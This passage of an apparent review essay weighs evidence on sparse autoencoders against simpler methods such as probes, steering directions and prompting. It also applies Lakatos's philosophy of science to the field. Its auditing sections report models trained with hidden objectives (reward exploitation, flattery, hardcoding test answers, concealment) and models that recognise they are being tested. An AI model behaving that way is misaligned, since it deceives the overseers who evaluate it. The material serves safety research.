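Human studies are expensive, and the automatic scores that might replace them disagree. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained three SAE designs on three vision models and three datasets. They adapted automated interpretation to images by having one model caption each patch and another predict a latent's activation from the captions. They also calculated a "monosemanticity" score, which is based on how similar a latent's images are. Averaged over their nine settings, the two measures rank the designs differently:

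| SAE design | Share of latents active | Automated interpretation | Monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.35 | 0.006 |
| Standard | 50% | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.08 | 0.022 |

A researcher who relied on automated interpretation would choose the design that ranks last on the other score. Chiaburu and colleagues compared automated interpretation with human judgments and found a correlation of 0.62, but the comparison covered only two latents and 14 images, and the plausible range is 0.13 to 0.87. Two of the designs were also hardly sparse, with a fifth or a half of all latents active at once, so their low scores are weak evidence against SAEs with the usual sparsity.

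Researchers may eventually have to replace directions as the unit of analysis, too. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) used an SAE to extract 32,000 concepts from DINOv2. Some were unlike anything in the earlier catalogues of units, such as concepts that are active everywhere in an image *except* on a particular object. The concepts' geometry also suggested that the model represents each one as a bounded region of activation space near certain typical examples, rather than as a direction that extends without limit. If so, pushing an activation along a concept's direction should strengthen the concept only until the activation leaves the region. Researchers can test this by intervening on the model.

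## Comparisons with simpler methods on practical tasks

Because many SAE benchmarks are noisy, researchers also compare SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) argues that if SAEs help people understand networks, they should improve performance on some real task that is hard to fake. SAEs have lost most such comparisons since 2024. How much these losses count against SAEs depends on whether a good SAE should have won.

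### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith and colleagues wanted a classifier that detects harmful requests to a chatbot, even when they are disguised in unfamiliar ways. The usual tool is a dense linear probe, which has a separate weight for every entry of the activation vector. Smith and colleagues expected a probe restricted to a few SAE latents to generalise better to unfamiliar data.

They reasoned that a probe can learn three kinds of pattern from its training examples: noise, which doesn't hold even for new examples of the same kind; spurious correlations, which hold only for that kind of example; and the true signal, which holds everywhere. With enough data, any probe learns to ignore noise, so its performance on unfamiliar data depends on how much it relies on spurious correlations. Suppose harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence,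 and the SAE has a latent for each. A probe limited to a few latents should then choose those, while a dense probe could also use many small spurious correlations.

The team used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test. Some harmful prompts were wrapped in text meant to get around a model's safety training. Other prompts looked harmful but were not, because an added instruction asked for something innocent, such as counting the words. The out-of-distribution prompts came from different datasets and used wrappers and instructions that were not in the probes' training data.

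The score was the AUC, the chance that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 out of distribution. The best single latent couldn't fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

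One possible explanation for the SAEs' weaker results was that they had been trained on the wrong data. The original SAEs were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, but not on the chatbot's replies. Smith and colleagues trained some SAEs from scratch on chat data and gave others extra training on it. The two approaches helped about equally, and the extra training closed about half of the gap to the dense probe. Adding the probing prompts to the SAE training data made no significant difference.

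A second check trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations instead of the activations themselves. The AUC fell by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts, but out of distribution it fell by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with the chat-trained one. This probe could use everything in the reconstruction, so the limit on the number of latents can't explain the whole failure. The SAE seems to discard information that matters for unfamiliar prompts. The evidence isn't quite conclusive, because the probe was trained only on familiar prompts and might have missed a better direction that the reconstructions still contained. Training a probe on reconstructions from the unfamiliar prompts would show whether they contain one.

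The experiment couldn't settle whether the SAE had learned the concept of harmful intent badly or the network has no simple concept of it. The SAE may also represent accidental patterns as cleanly as real ones, in which case limiting the number of latents doesn't protect against them. Smith and colleagues suspected a mixture of these explanations, and in hindsight they were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should have beaten the dense probe. The dense probe scored 0.999, so the SAE could at best have tied. Its failure to tie still shows that these SAEs had no convenient latent for a concept people care about.

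### 113 datasets and a better baseline

A single task may happen to suit one method, so Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes/no classification datasets, with questions such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a named athlete plays basketball. Working mainly in Gemma 2 9B, they trained SAE probes on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with logistic regression and four other standard classifiers trained on the original activations.

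The team simulated an engineer who picks a method for each dataset using validation data and only then looks at the test data, because choosing the best of many SAE probes by their test scores would have overstated the SAEs' performance. They did this once with the baselines alone and once with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, the engineer would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance was slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

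Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more when data was poor, because a ready-made list of concepts should make up for missing examples. They tried training sets as small as two examples, classes split as unevenly as 5% to 95%, and training sets with up to half of the labels flipped. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these cases. On eight datasets whose test data differed in kind from the training data, such as prompts translated into another language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

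One of those eight shows where the failure came from. The task was to detect the phrase "living room". One latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French prompts because it didn't respond to the French phrase. The latent was labeled "mentions of living rooms", but it had learned something closer to an English expression than a concept. Irrelevant latents were not the main problem. When the team removed latents that looked irrelevant to the task, the AUC rose by only 0.024 and 0.052 on this dataset and one other, much less than the drop from familiar to unfamiliar data.

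SAEs did look promising at one point. Researchers at Anthropic had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones on a single dataset when the probes used every word of the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues had been using only the last word, so they took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt instead. The share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose about ninefold. They then built a baseline that could also use the whole prompt:

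score = Σₜ aₜ (hₜ · v), where aₜ = exp(hₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(hₛ · q)

Here hₜ is the activation at word t. Training sets q, which determines how much weight each word gets, and v, which determines what the probe reads from each word.

| SAE probe | Baseline | Datasets on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last word | Last word | 2.2% |
| Whole prompt | Last word | 19.6% |
| Better of the two, chosen on validation data | Better of last word and whole prompt, chosen the same way | 8.7% |

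More than half of the apparent advantage disappeared. The Anthropic researchers had also given their baseline the whole prompt, but they took the highest value of each activation entry separately, which works poorly because a single entry may not mean anything by itself.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the comparison at the layer where the baselines did best, which biased it toward the baselines. A dense probe can combine many weak cues at almost any layer, whereas a sparse probe needs a layer where the SAE has a few latents close to the concept. Choosing the best layer for each method would have been fairer, though it's hard to believe that this would turn 2.2% into a majority. Other researchers have reported positive results for SAE classifiers, but against baselines that used only the last word. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that this may not explain all of the disagreement, since the studies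 also used different data and selected latents differently.

### Steering towards a named concept

Steering means changing activations to make a model write about something, or write in a certain way. With an SAE, the researcher picks a latent, takes its direction d from the decoder, and adds a multiple of it to the activation at every word:

h ← h + αd

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2. A language model gives each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, while a single 0 makes the overall score 0. The benchmark also tests concept detection, measured by AUC. The table gives averages over four layers, two in each model.

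| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means, a very simple method, beat the SAE on both tasks. It takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction.

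The last two rows show that the SAE's poor detection came mostly from its labels. The concepts were taken from labels that a language model had written for the latents, and when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to find a better latent in the same SAE, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that counted words scored 0.914, so the higher score doesn't show that the SAE captured much beyond word counts. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering. The linear probe was excellent at detection but even worse than the SAE at steering, so a direction that detects a concept doesn't necessarily produce it.

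Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels were partly to blame. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, then labelled latents without using a language model. They ran Gemma on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and matched latents to the posts' user-assigned topic tags. They kept the 50 best matches per site, and on several sites the steering scores came close to Wu and colleagues' figure for LoRA, though prompting was still better. When they sampled 100 latents at random and kept the old labels, the scores were roughly as poor as Wu and colleagues had reported, so the improvement came from selecting and labelling latents rather than from a better SAE.

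This is a real improvement, but "close to LoRA" overstates it, because the LoRA figure comes from the original 500 concepts and Jørgensen and Hansen didn't run LoRA on the new topics. Prompting scored higher on those topics than on the old ones, probably because "baseball" is an easier target than many automatic labels, and LoRA might have improved as well. The researchers also chose the latents first and then steered towards whatever those latents represented, so the result shows that some latents are good controls, but not that a user who names a concept will find a good latent for it.

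For steering, the choice of latent seems to matter more than how interpretable the SAE is. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared their automated interpretation scores with their steering scores. The rank correlation was 0.298, so in a random pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one was also better for steering about 65% of the time. They then selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's next-word predictions. This raised steering scores by about 53% over the best earlier selection rule, and among the selected latents the correlation with interpretability disappeared.

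Simple directions remain hard to beat. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark on making a model answer in a chosen language, where difference in means scored 84.5 on the original activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

### Removing knowledge

In unlearning, the reverse of steering, researchers try to remove a subject from a model without harming the rest. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tested this on two small Gemma chat models with a set of questions about hazardous biology. Setting the relevant latents to zero didn't work, but setting them to negative values did. Changing a single latent this way could remove the answers to some questions with few side effects outside biology. Covering more topics required changing several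 latents at once, which caused side effects similar to or larger than those of an existing method based on fine-tuning.

Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the SAEs or the way of intervening would have to improve. Later work has mostly changed the intervention. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one method that first classifies the input and edits latents only when the forbidden subject comes up, and others that use an SAE to guide permanent changes to the model's weights. A fair ranking of the methods would require the same target knowledge, the same tests of what the model should retain, and the same attempts to teach the removed knowledge back. Without such a comparison, the 2024 result is best read as evidence about fixed edits to latents, because an SAE that is too imprecise for edits to every input may still be good enough for occasional ones.

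### Concepts nobody has named yet

All of these tests start from a concept that the researcher can name, and Peng and colleagues see the least use for SAEs in that case. A researcher who can name a concept can collect examples of it and train a probe on them, or put the concept in a prompt. Neither method helps a researcher find out which concept matters, whereas an SAE supplies a long but manageable list of candidates to search.

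They add that errors do less damage in discovery. If a latent for sarcasm misses half of all sarcastic texts, a sarcasm detector built on it is bad. But if a researcher only uses the same latent to form the hypothesis that sarcastic headlines get more clicks, they can label the headlines for sarcasm directly and test the hypothesis without the latent.

Their main example is HypotheSAEs, a system from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of whole texts, selects the latents that best predict an outcome such as clicks, and uses a language model to describe each one. Each description is a hypothesis, such as that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks. On artificial datasets with known answers, the system beat the baselines by at least 0.06 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false hypotheses. According to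 Peng and colleagues, the baselines included prompting a language model, older methods based on word frequencies and topics, and the same procedure without the SAE. On real data, the system also produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and raters found them more helpful.

This is the most convincing result in favor of SAEs in this literature, because the comparison without the SAE shows how much the SAE contributes. But the two papers share a lead author, Rajiv Movva. HypotheSAEs also explains a dataset rather than a language model. It identifies what predicts clicks in a set of headlines, and would be just as useful if the latents had nothing to do with how any language model works.

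Faults in datasets are another kind of unknown. Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated their harmful and harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before the main comparison. This also kept the dense probe from learning them, so the final scores understate what the SAE contributed.

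Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes. One latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, and its output often differed from the labels of a well-known grammar dataset. By majority vote, three language models judged about 25% of a sample of those labels to be wrong. In another dataset, a latent for punctuation separated human from AI-written text, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. But the team then used logistic regression to find both problems, by looking at the examples where its predictions differed from the labels or at the words that activated it most. The SAE still had some advantages, since its latents were already labelled and it can list several separate patterns that an ordinary probe blends into one score.

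### Searching for hidden behaviour

Safety researchers most want to discover unknown faults in a model, so auditing is an important test of Peng and colleagues' argument. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, four teams investigated a language model without knowing that its trainers had given it a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers. Three teams found the objective. They used SAEs, but they also searched the training data and tried to trick the model into revealing it, so the result shows that an audit can work but not how much the SAEs contributed.

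In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such audits repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and not to confess to it. The agent could always chat with the model and got one extra tool in each condition. It investigated every model 16 times per tool and then made up to ten guesses.

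With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second language model write many opening passages, which the audited model continued as plain text. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. This is a problem for the argument about unknown concepts, because the agent didn't know what it was looking for and simpler tools still did better.

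One model, which was sceptical of AI regulation, was a striking exception. The agent identified this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, whose latents pointed it towards regulation and criticism of government. But with each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. The model was also one of the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used while developing the tools, so it isn't a fresh test.

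The poor overall result may be due as much to the agent as to the SAE. One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE surfaced latents for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good lead, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have followed the lead. Sheshadri and colleagues could test this by rerunning the benchmark with a stronger agent and checking whether the SAE's contribution grows.

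AI companies already use SAEs in audits of real models. For the September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers compared how active latents were on safety tests early and late in the last stage of training. Some of the latents whose activity grew most represented fake or suspicious content. This suggested that the model was getting better at recognising tests, which would make its good behaviour in them less reassuring. When the researchers suppressed such representations, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. This is good evidence that SAEs are useful, because the researchers found a specific worry using the latents and then supported it with an intervention. However, they might have had the same worry from reading the model's output carefully, since Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Once they had the concept, they could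 also find directions for it without an SAE, by contrasting pairs of prompts.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a similar example. On some maths problems, the model worked out one answer but kept writing another, and latents with labels related to panic and frustration were active. The model's written reasoning already sounded distressed, so the latents mainly support what a reader would have guessed. Neither case is a controlled comparison, but both show that professional auditors find SAEs worth running. This is weaker evidence than outperforming another tool, but it comes from a more realistic setting than most benchmarks.

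### What a lost comparison counts against

Losing to a simpler method is weak evidence against a method if a perfect version of it would also have lost. Kantamneni and colleagues' results with plenty of labelled examples were almost inevitable, since an SAE adds no information to the activations. Their tests with few examples or unfamiliar data are stronger evidence because a good list of concepts could have helped there, though they acknowledge that a network's true features might have given only a mild advantage. They suggest checking this on small networks, such as ones trained to play board games, where researchers know the relevant features. If a probe on the known features also loses to logistic regression, the task was a bad test of SAEs, but if that probe wins and the SAE still loses, the SAE is at fault.

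Researchers can test whether the problem lies only in a method's current version by changing one part at a time. For SAEs, changing how people label, select and use latents has helped a good deal, as in the work on steering, while changing the dictionary has helped less. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer ones were slightly better for probing, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Those designs were mostly meant to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity, so the result is stronger evidence against continuing to optimise that trade-off than against training a dictionary for a different objective.

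Losses to simpler methods count against the basic idea only if they persist across versions and include tasks where the method ought to win. The evidence is close to meeting both conditions against the claim that SAEs are the best way for people to detect or control a concept they can already name. Prompting will probably stay ahead on steering even if SAEs improve, because companies train chatbots to follow instructions. There is much less evidence on discovery. It includes one clear win on text data, one poor result in automated audits, and several useful finds that simpler methods could probably have matched.

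Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known, and trying simple directions before training a dictionary. An SAE makes more sense when many people will study different questions about the same model, because they can all use it once it has been trained and labelled. Nearly all of the comparisons above cover one question at a time and don't measure how long a person takes to answer it. To test discovery better, researchers could plant several unrelated faults in a model or dataset and give two groups of investigators the same few hours to find them, with only one group allowed to use the SAE.

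## What the history of abandoned and revived methods shows

Researchers have repaired SAEs many times since 2023, yet the repaired versions still lose most comparisons on concepts that people can name. This record could belong to a method that needs only a few more repairs or to one that will never succeed. Philosophers of science have tried to tell the two apart by looking at the repairs themselves. In some older cases, such as neural networks, the outcome is known.

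### Lakatos on good and bad repairs

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists should judge a series of theories rather than one theory at a time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains, he called such a series a research programme. It has a *hard core* of ideas that its supporters won't give up, and a *protective belt* of assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. For example, Newton's laws were a hard core and the list of known planets was part of the belt, so astronomers could explain Uranus's odd orbit by adding a planet instead of changing the laws.

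Lakatos saw nothing wrong with protecting the core. Copernicus's theory implied that nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones as the Earth moves, and astronomers didn't detect this until 1838, almost three centuries after he published. They would have been wrong to abandon the theory sooner. But a programme is *progressive* only if its new versions predict surprising facts and some of those predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if the repairs predict nothing new, or if the new predictions keep failing. Halley used Newton's theory to predict when and where a comet would return, and it did. Marxists, by contrast, had expected the first socialist revolution to happen in an advanced industrial country, and they explained why it happened in Russia only after the fact.

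Lakatos later accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's amendment that a known fact can still count as a new prediction if nobody designed the programme's core to explain it. Astronomers had known about Mercury's orbit for decades, but Einstein developed general relativity to solve other problems, so the orbit counts in the theory's favour. Similarly, an SAE designed to reduce absorption deserves little credit for reducing it, but would deserve more if it also turned out to be better at removing dangerous knowledge.

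### The repairs to sparse autoencoders

The hard core of the SAE programme is the claim that a network represents concepts as directions, only a few of which are active at once. The belt includes the encoder, the sparsity penalty, the dictionary size and the training data. agarriga says two teams developed SAEs for language models in 2023 because the main stream of activations in a transformer has no built-in axes along which simple concepts are likely to lie. agarriga attributes much of the later enthusiasm to the charisma of Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, and to the many young researchers he mentored. If so, the number of papers on SAEs is poor evidence of how well they work.

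| First released | Design | Flaw it addressed | What it predicted beyond that flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | SAE with an L1 penalty | Neurons with several meanings | Latents are easier to label than neurons. Early tests agreed, but random controls later weakened this evidence |
| April 2024 | Gated | The penalty shrinks activations | Very little about networks |
| June 2024 | TopK | Shrinkage, and sparsity that is hard to set | How fast reconstruction error falls with more computing |
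| July 2024 | JumpReLU | One activation threshold doesn't suit every latent | Very little about networks |
| December 2024 | Matryoshka | Absorption | A closer match to real hierarchies of concepts, with mixed results on artificial data |

The Gated SAE is a typical repair. Suppose a latent should have activation a, and the SAE gives it activation z. Training with an L1 penalty minimises (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so every active latent comes out too weak. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues separated the decision about whether a latent is active from the estimate of its strength, and penalised only the decision. This improved reconstruction at a given sparsity. The repair was sound engineering, but it corrected a bias caused by the penalty, and would have worked whether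 or not the latents were the network's own concepts.

TopK came with a more ambitious forecast. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025), first released in June 2024, fitted a formula to SAEs trained on GPT-4's activations:

L = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

L is the normalised reconstruction error, and C is the compute used as a fraction of GPT-4's training compute. The formula predicts an error of about 0.41 when C is a billionth and 0.24 when C is a hundred-thousandth, and it never goes below 0.09. A larger run could prove this prediction wrong, but the prediction covers only the SAE's error, not what GPT-4 represents.

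Repairs like this can still be worthwhile. In an online discussion of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, one of the paper's contributors hoped that a reliable recipe would let researchers reach the limitations of SAEs faster, with less doubt about whether they had trained them well. That seems right, since the losses in 2025 would have been easier to dismiss if they had come from the SAEs of 2023.

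The riskier predictions about networks mostly came from people using or analysing SAEs rather than redesigning them. DeepMind's team predicted that a probe on a few latents would generalise better to unfamiliar harmful requests, but it generalised worse. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg predicted that general features that vanish as an SAE grows would return in even larger ones, and this largely held in two embedding models. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah listed five hurdles ahead, including features spread over several layers. A few months later, the company released a dictionary that spans layers. Lakatos thought a healthy programme should plan its repairs like this instead of waiting for each failure.

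Some researchers are now revising the core. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, start from growing evidence that many concepts lie along curved surfaces rather than independent straight lines, and ask when an SAE can capture such a surface. In *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, Goodfire accepts that straight lines are not the universal building blocks, but argues that a group of latents can trace a shape that no single latent can. On artificial data containing doughnuts, spheres and Möbius strips, an SAE recovered the shapes in three ways, depending on how many directions it used for each reconstruction. This revision could be a retreat, since almost any set of latents traces some shape. It would be progress if researchers could use it to predict the shape of a concept in a language model before measuring it.

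On this record, the 2024 redesigns look like a degenerating series of claims about networks, even though each improved the metrics it targeted. The wider programme is harder to judge because it has made a few risky predictions, some of which held and some of which failed.

### Feyerabend's objection

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend pointed out that a degenerating programme can recover, so Lakatos's standard has practical force only with a time limit. A limit of ten bad years, for example, would make scientists abandon some programmes that would have recovered in the eleventh. Without a limit, they can always say that the recovery is still to come.

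Lakatos replied that he was appraising research programmes, not advising scientists. In his view, scientists may stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit publicly that it is degenerating. Feyerabend compared this to a police force that may call people criminals but never arrest them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos threatens in his surviving letters to demolish this objection, but the letters contain no worked-out answer, and the problem is still open.

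An embarrassing case supports Feyerabend. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that the environmental programme for explaining group differences in IQ scores was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later, James Flynn documented large rises in scores from one generation to the next. Heredity could not explain those rises, and the environmental programme took the lead.

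But Lakatos's reply is more useful than Feyerabend allowed, because an honest appraisal changes what other people do, including funders and students choosing a thesis topic, even if nobody has to follow it. The DeepMind team's public account of its disappointing results was such an appraisal.

### Accepting an idea and pursuing it

Part of the dispute goes away if researchers separate two decisions. To accept an idea is to treat it as knowledge. To pursue it is to spend time finding out whether it is any good, which requires much less evidence. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, express the value of pursuing an idea H as

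P(H) = expected epistemic value − expected practical cost

Pursuing an idea can end with the researcher accepting it, rejecting it or remaining undecided. The expected value is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability, and the expected effort is calculated the same way. Suppose a researcher gives an idea a 10% chance of acceptance, worth 100 units, a 60% chance of rejection, worth 10, and a 30% chance of no verdict, worth nothing. The expected value is 10 + 6 = 16 units. If the expected effort is equivalent to 5 units, the idea is worth pursuing unless the same effort would achieve more elsewhere, even though the researcher thinks it is probably false. A better test that turned every "no verdict" into a rejection would add 3 units to the expected value.

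Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and knowledge and working hours have different units. The formula still helps show which quantity a piece of evidence changes. For example, losing on a benchmark mostly lowers the chance of acceptance, while a faster way of running experiments reduces the working hours needed without changing that chance.

Repairs are quickly becoming easier to try. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher told Anthropic's model Claude to improve an SAE on a benchmark of planted features and left it running overnight. The F1 score rose from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, with occasional human input, it reached 0.97, matching a logistic regression probe. One improvement came from an algorithm in a 2010 paper that the researcher had never heard of. With less effort needed for each repair, many more are worth trying. But Lakatos's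 question also becomes more pressing, because a machine that can produce a new variant every night can also produce repairs that yield no predictions about a real language model. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues warn of "illusions of pursuitworthiness", where deep learning makes an idea so easy to explore that scientists overrate it.

### Neural networks after the perceptron

Neural networks are the favourite example of people who warn against giving up too early. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s, adds up weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold θ. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved strict limits on what such machines can compute. The best-known example is "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂, this requires

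w₁ > θ, w₂ > θ, 0 ≤ θ and w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

The first two conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. More data or training can't fix this, so a perceptron with one layer of weights is doomed for this task.

A network with an extra layer can compute exclusive-or. One unit detects that at least one input is 1, another detects that both are, and the output unit turns on when the first is active and the second is not. Researchers knew this in 1969, but they lacked a good way to train the extra layer. A unit with a sharp threshold usually gives the same output after a tiny change in its weights, so training has no slope to follow. Minsky and Papert suspected that networks with more layers would also prove a dead end, but they presented this as an intuition, not a theorem. Interest in neural networks fell, though historians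 disagree about how much their book, *Perceptrons*, contributed.

Researchers then replaced the sharp threshold with a smooth curve and used backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affects the error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made this method widely known in 1986, and by 1989 a team at Bell Labs had a network that read handwritten postcodes. Even so, many researchers turned to other methods afterwards. The decisive result came in 2012, when a network trained on 1.2 million photos won the ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. By then researchers had far more data and much faster chips.

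Some signs that the fault was fixable were visible in 1969. The proof covered only a restricted kind of network, a solution outside that restriction already existed on paper, and people could say which part was missing. Feyerabend's point applies here, because no one could have predicted from these signs that the missing part would take 17 years to become widely known, or that the ImageNet result would come another 26 years later.

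The same signs can help researchers judge interpretability methods. For saliency rules that pass back only positive values, the restriction in the proof is the rule that defines the method, so there is no fix comparable to adding a layer to the perceptron. The one-pass encoder of an SAE is more like the perceptron, since researchers can name the replacement and have started testing it. But nobody has a correct dictionary for even one real model, which is what the claim that SAEs can recover a language model's true concepts would need as its equivalent of the two-layer solution.

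### How probes came back

Researchers never abandoned probes, but control tasks in 2019 made a probe's accuracy look like weak evidence about a network. By early 2026, both Google and Anthropic were using probes to monitor chatbots.

A large part of the reason was that probes need little computation. The chatbot has already computed its activations, so a linear probe on 5,000 of them needs only about 5,000 multiplications per word. A separate language model with 10 billion parameters monitoring the same conversation needs about 10 billion. In June 2025, McKenzie and colleagues reported that probes could flag high-stakes conversations about as well as medium-sized language models, with roughly a millionth of the computing. In January 2026, Anthropic described a system that screens every exchange with classifiers that need little computing and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier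 that needs more. With probes included, the system used about a fortieth as much computing as the company's baseline and refused only 0.05% of real traffic.

The claim had changed as well. The critics in 2019 wanted to know what the network had learned. For a company that wants to block requests for help with cyberattacks, it doesn't matter whether the network or the probe learned to recognise them. The company needs the probe to keep working when users phrase things in new ways, and probes now have trouble with that. Google DeepMind researchers found in January 2026 that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. For example, if a probe averages its score over 100,000 words, a harmful passage of 100 words will barely change the result. The researchers improved the results by using more varied training data and probes that give more weight to the highest scores, and Google DeepMind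 then used probes in Gemini.

The critics were right about what probes prove, but probes turned out to be valuable anyway. A reader in 2019 could have noticed that the criticism did not cast doubt on the probes' accuracy. It would have been harder to foresee that companies would need to screen millions of conversations cheaply.

### Was the disappointment foreseeable?

Potts has seen neural networks, language generation and reinforcement learning each go from unfashionable to central, so he is wary of steering people away from any area (*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, 2025). He prefers to proceed "claim by claim". He also argues that interpretability has already improved models. In 2013, for instance, Zeiler and Fergus used a new visualisation method to design a better ImageNet classifier. Their method is closely related to guided backpropagation, so even a family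 of methods that has done poorly in randomisation tests has helped engineers.

This argument suffers from survivorship bias. Its examples are all fields that recovered, because people remember those. Suppose that researchers dismiss 100 methods and 5 later succeed. A history of great methods will mention all 5 and few of the other 95, so its readers may conclude that dismissal means very little, even though the researchers were right 95% of the time. To estimate the chance that SAEs will recover, one would need a list of dismissed methods, made at the time they were dismissed so that it includes those since forgotten. No such list seems to exist for interpretability.

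Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather, which scientists study through large-scale patterns rather than molecule by molecule. They also argue that because a model's weights fill terabytes, a paragraph cannot explain its behaviour without leaving out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Potts replies to such arguments that people built these networks and can inspect every part of them, which biologists cannot do with a cell. Neither argument is decisive. Being able to inspect every weight doesn't make a model's behaviour simple enough to explain briefly, but researchers don't need a complete explanation to find a hidden fault.

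The AI Frontiers article also lists disappointments going back to 2015. Besides feature visualisation, saliency maps and SAEs, they include a neuron in BERT whose apparent meaning changed when researchers used a different set of sentences. Another is a months-long study of a 70-billion-parameter model, in which the components researchers had identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly. This list has its own selection problem, because it leaves out probes. Representation engineering, the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, works with directions in a network's activations, much as probes do.

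In late 2025, after DeepMind's team had moved further away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, Hendrycks called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". People tend to overrate how predictable an event was once they know it happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about little-known historical events and told some of them an ending. Those people rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when it was false, and were mostly unaware that being told it had influenced them.

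Hendrycks is less open to this charge than most, because he put his doubts in writing. In the Alignment Newsletter, he explained that a 2021 research agenda he had co-written called for work on specific problems that were "more tractable and neglected", rather than on interpretability in general. More than a year before the first SAEs for language models, Woodside and Hendrycks (2022), in *Open problems in AI X-Risk [PAIS #5]*, gave transparency research their lowest rating for tractability and complained that it had not met its own goals.

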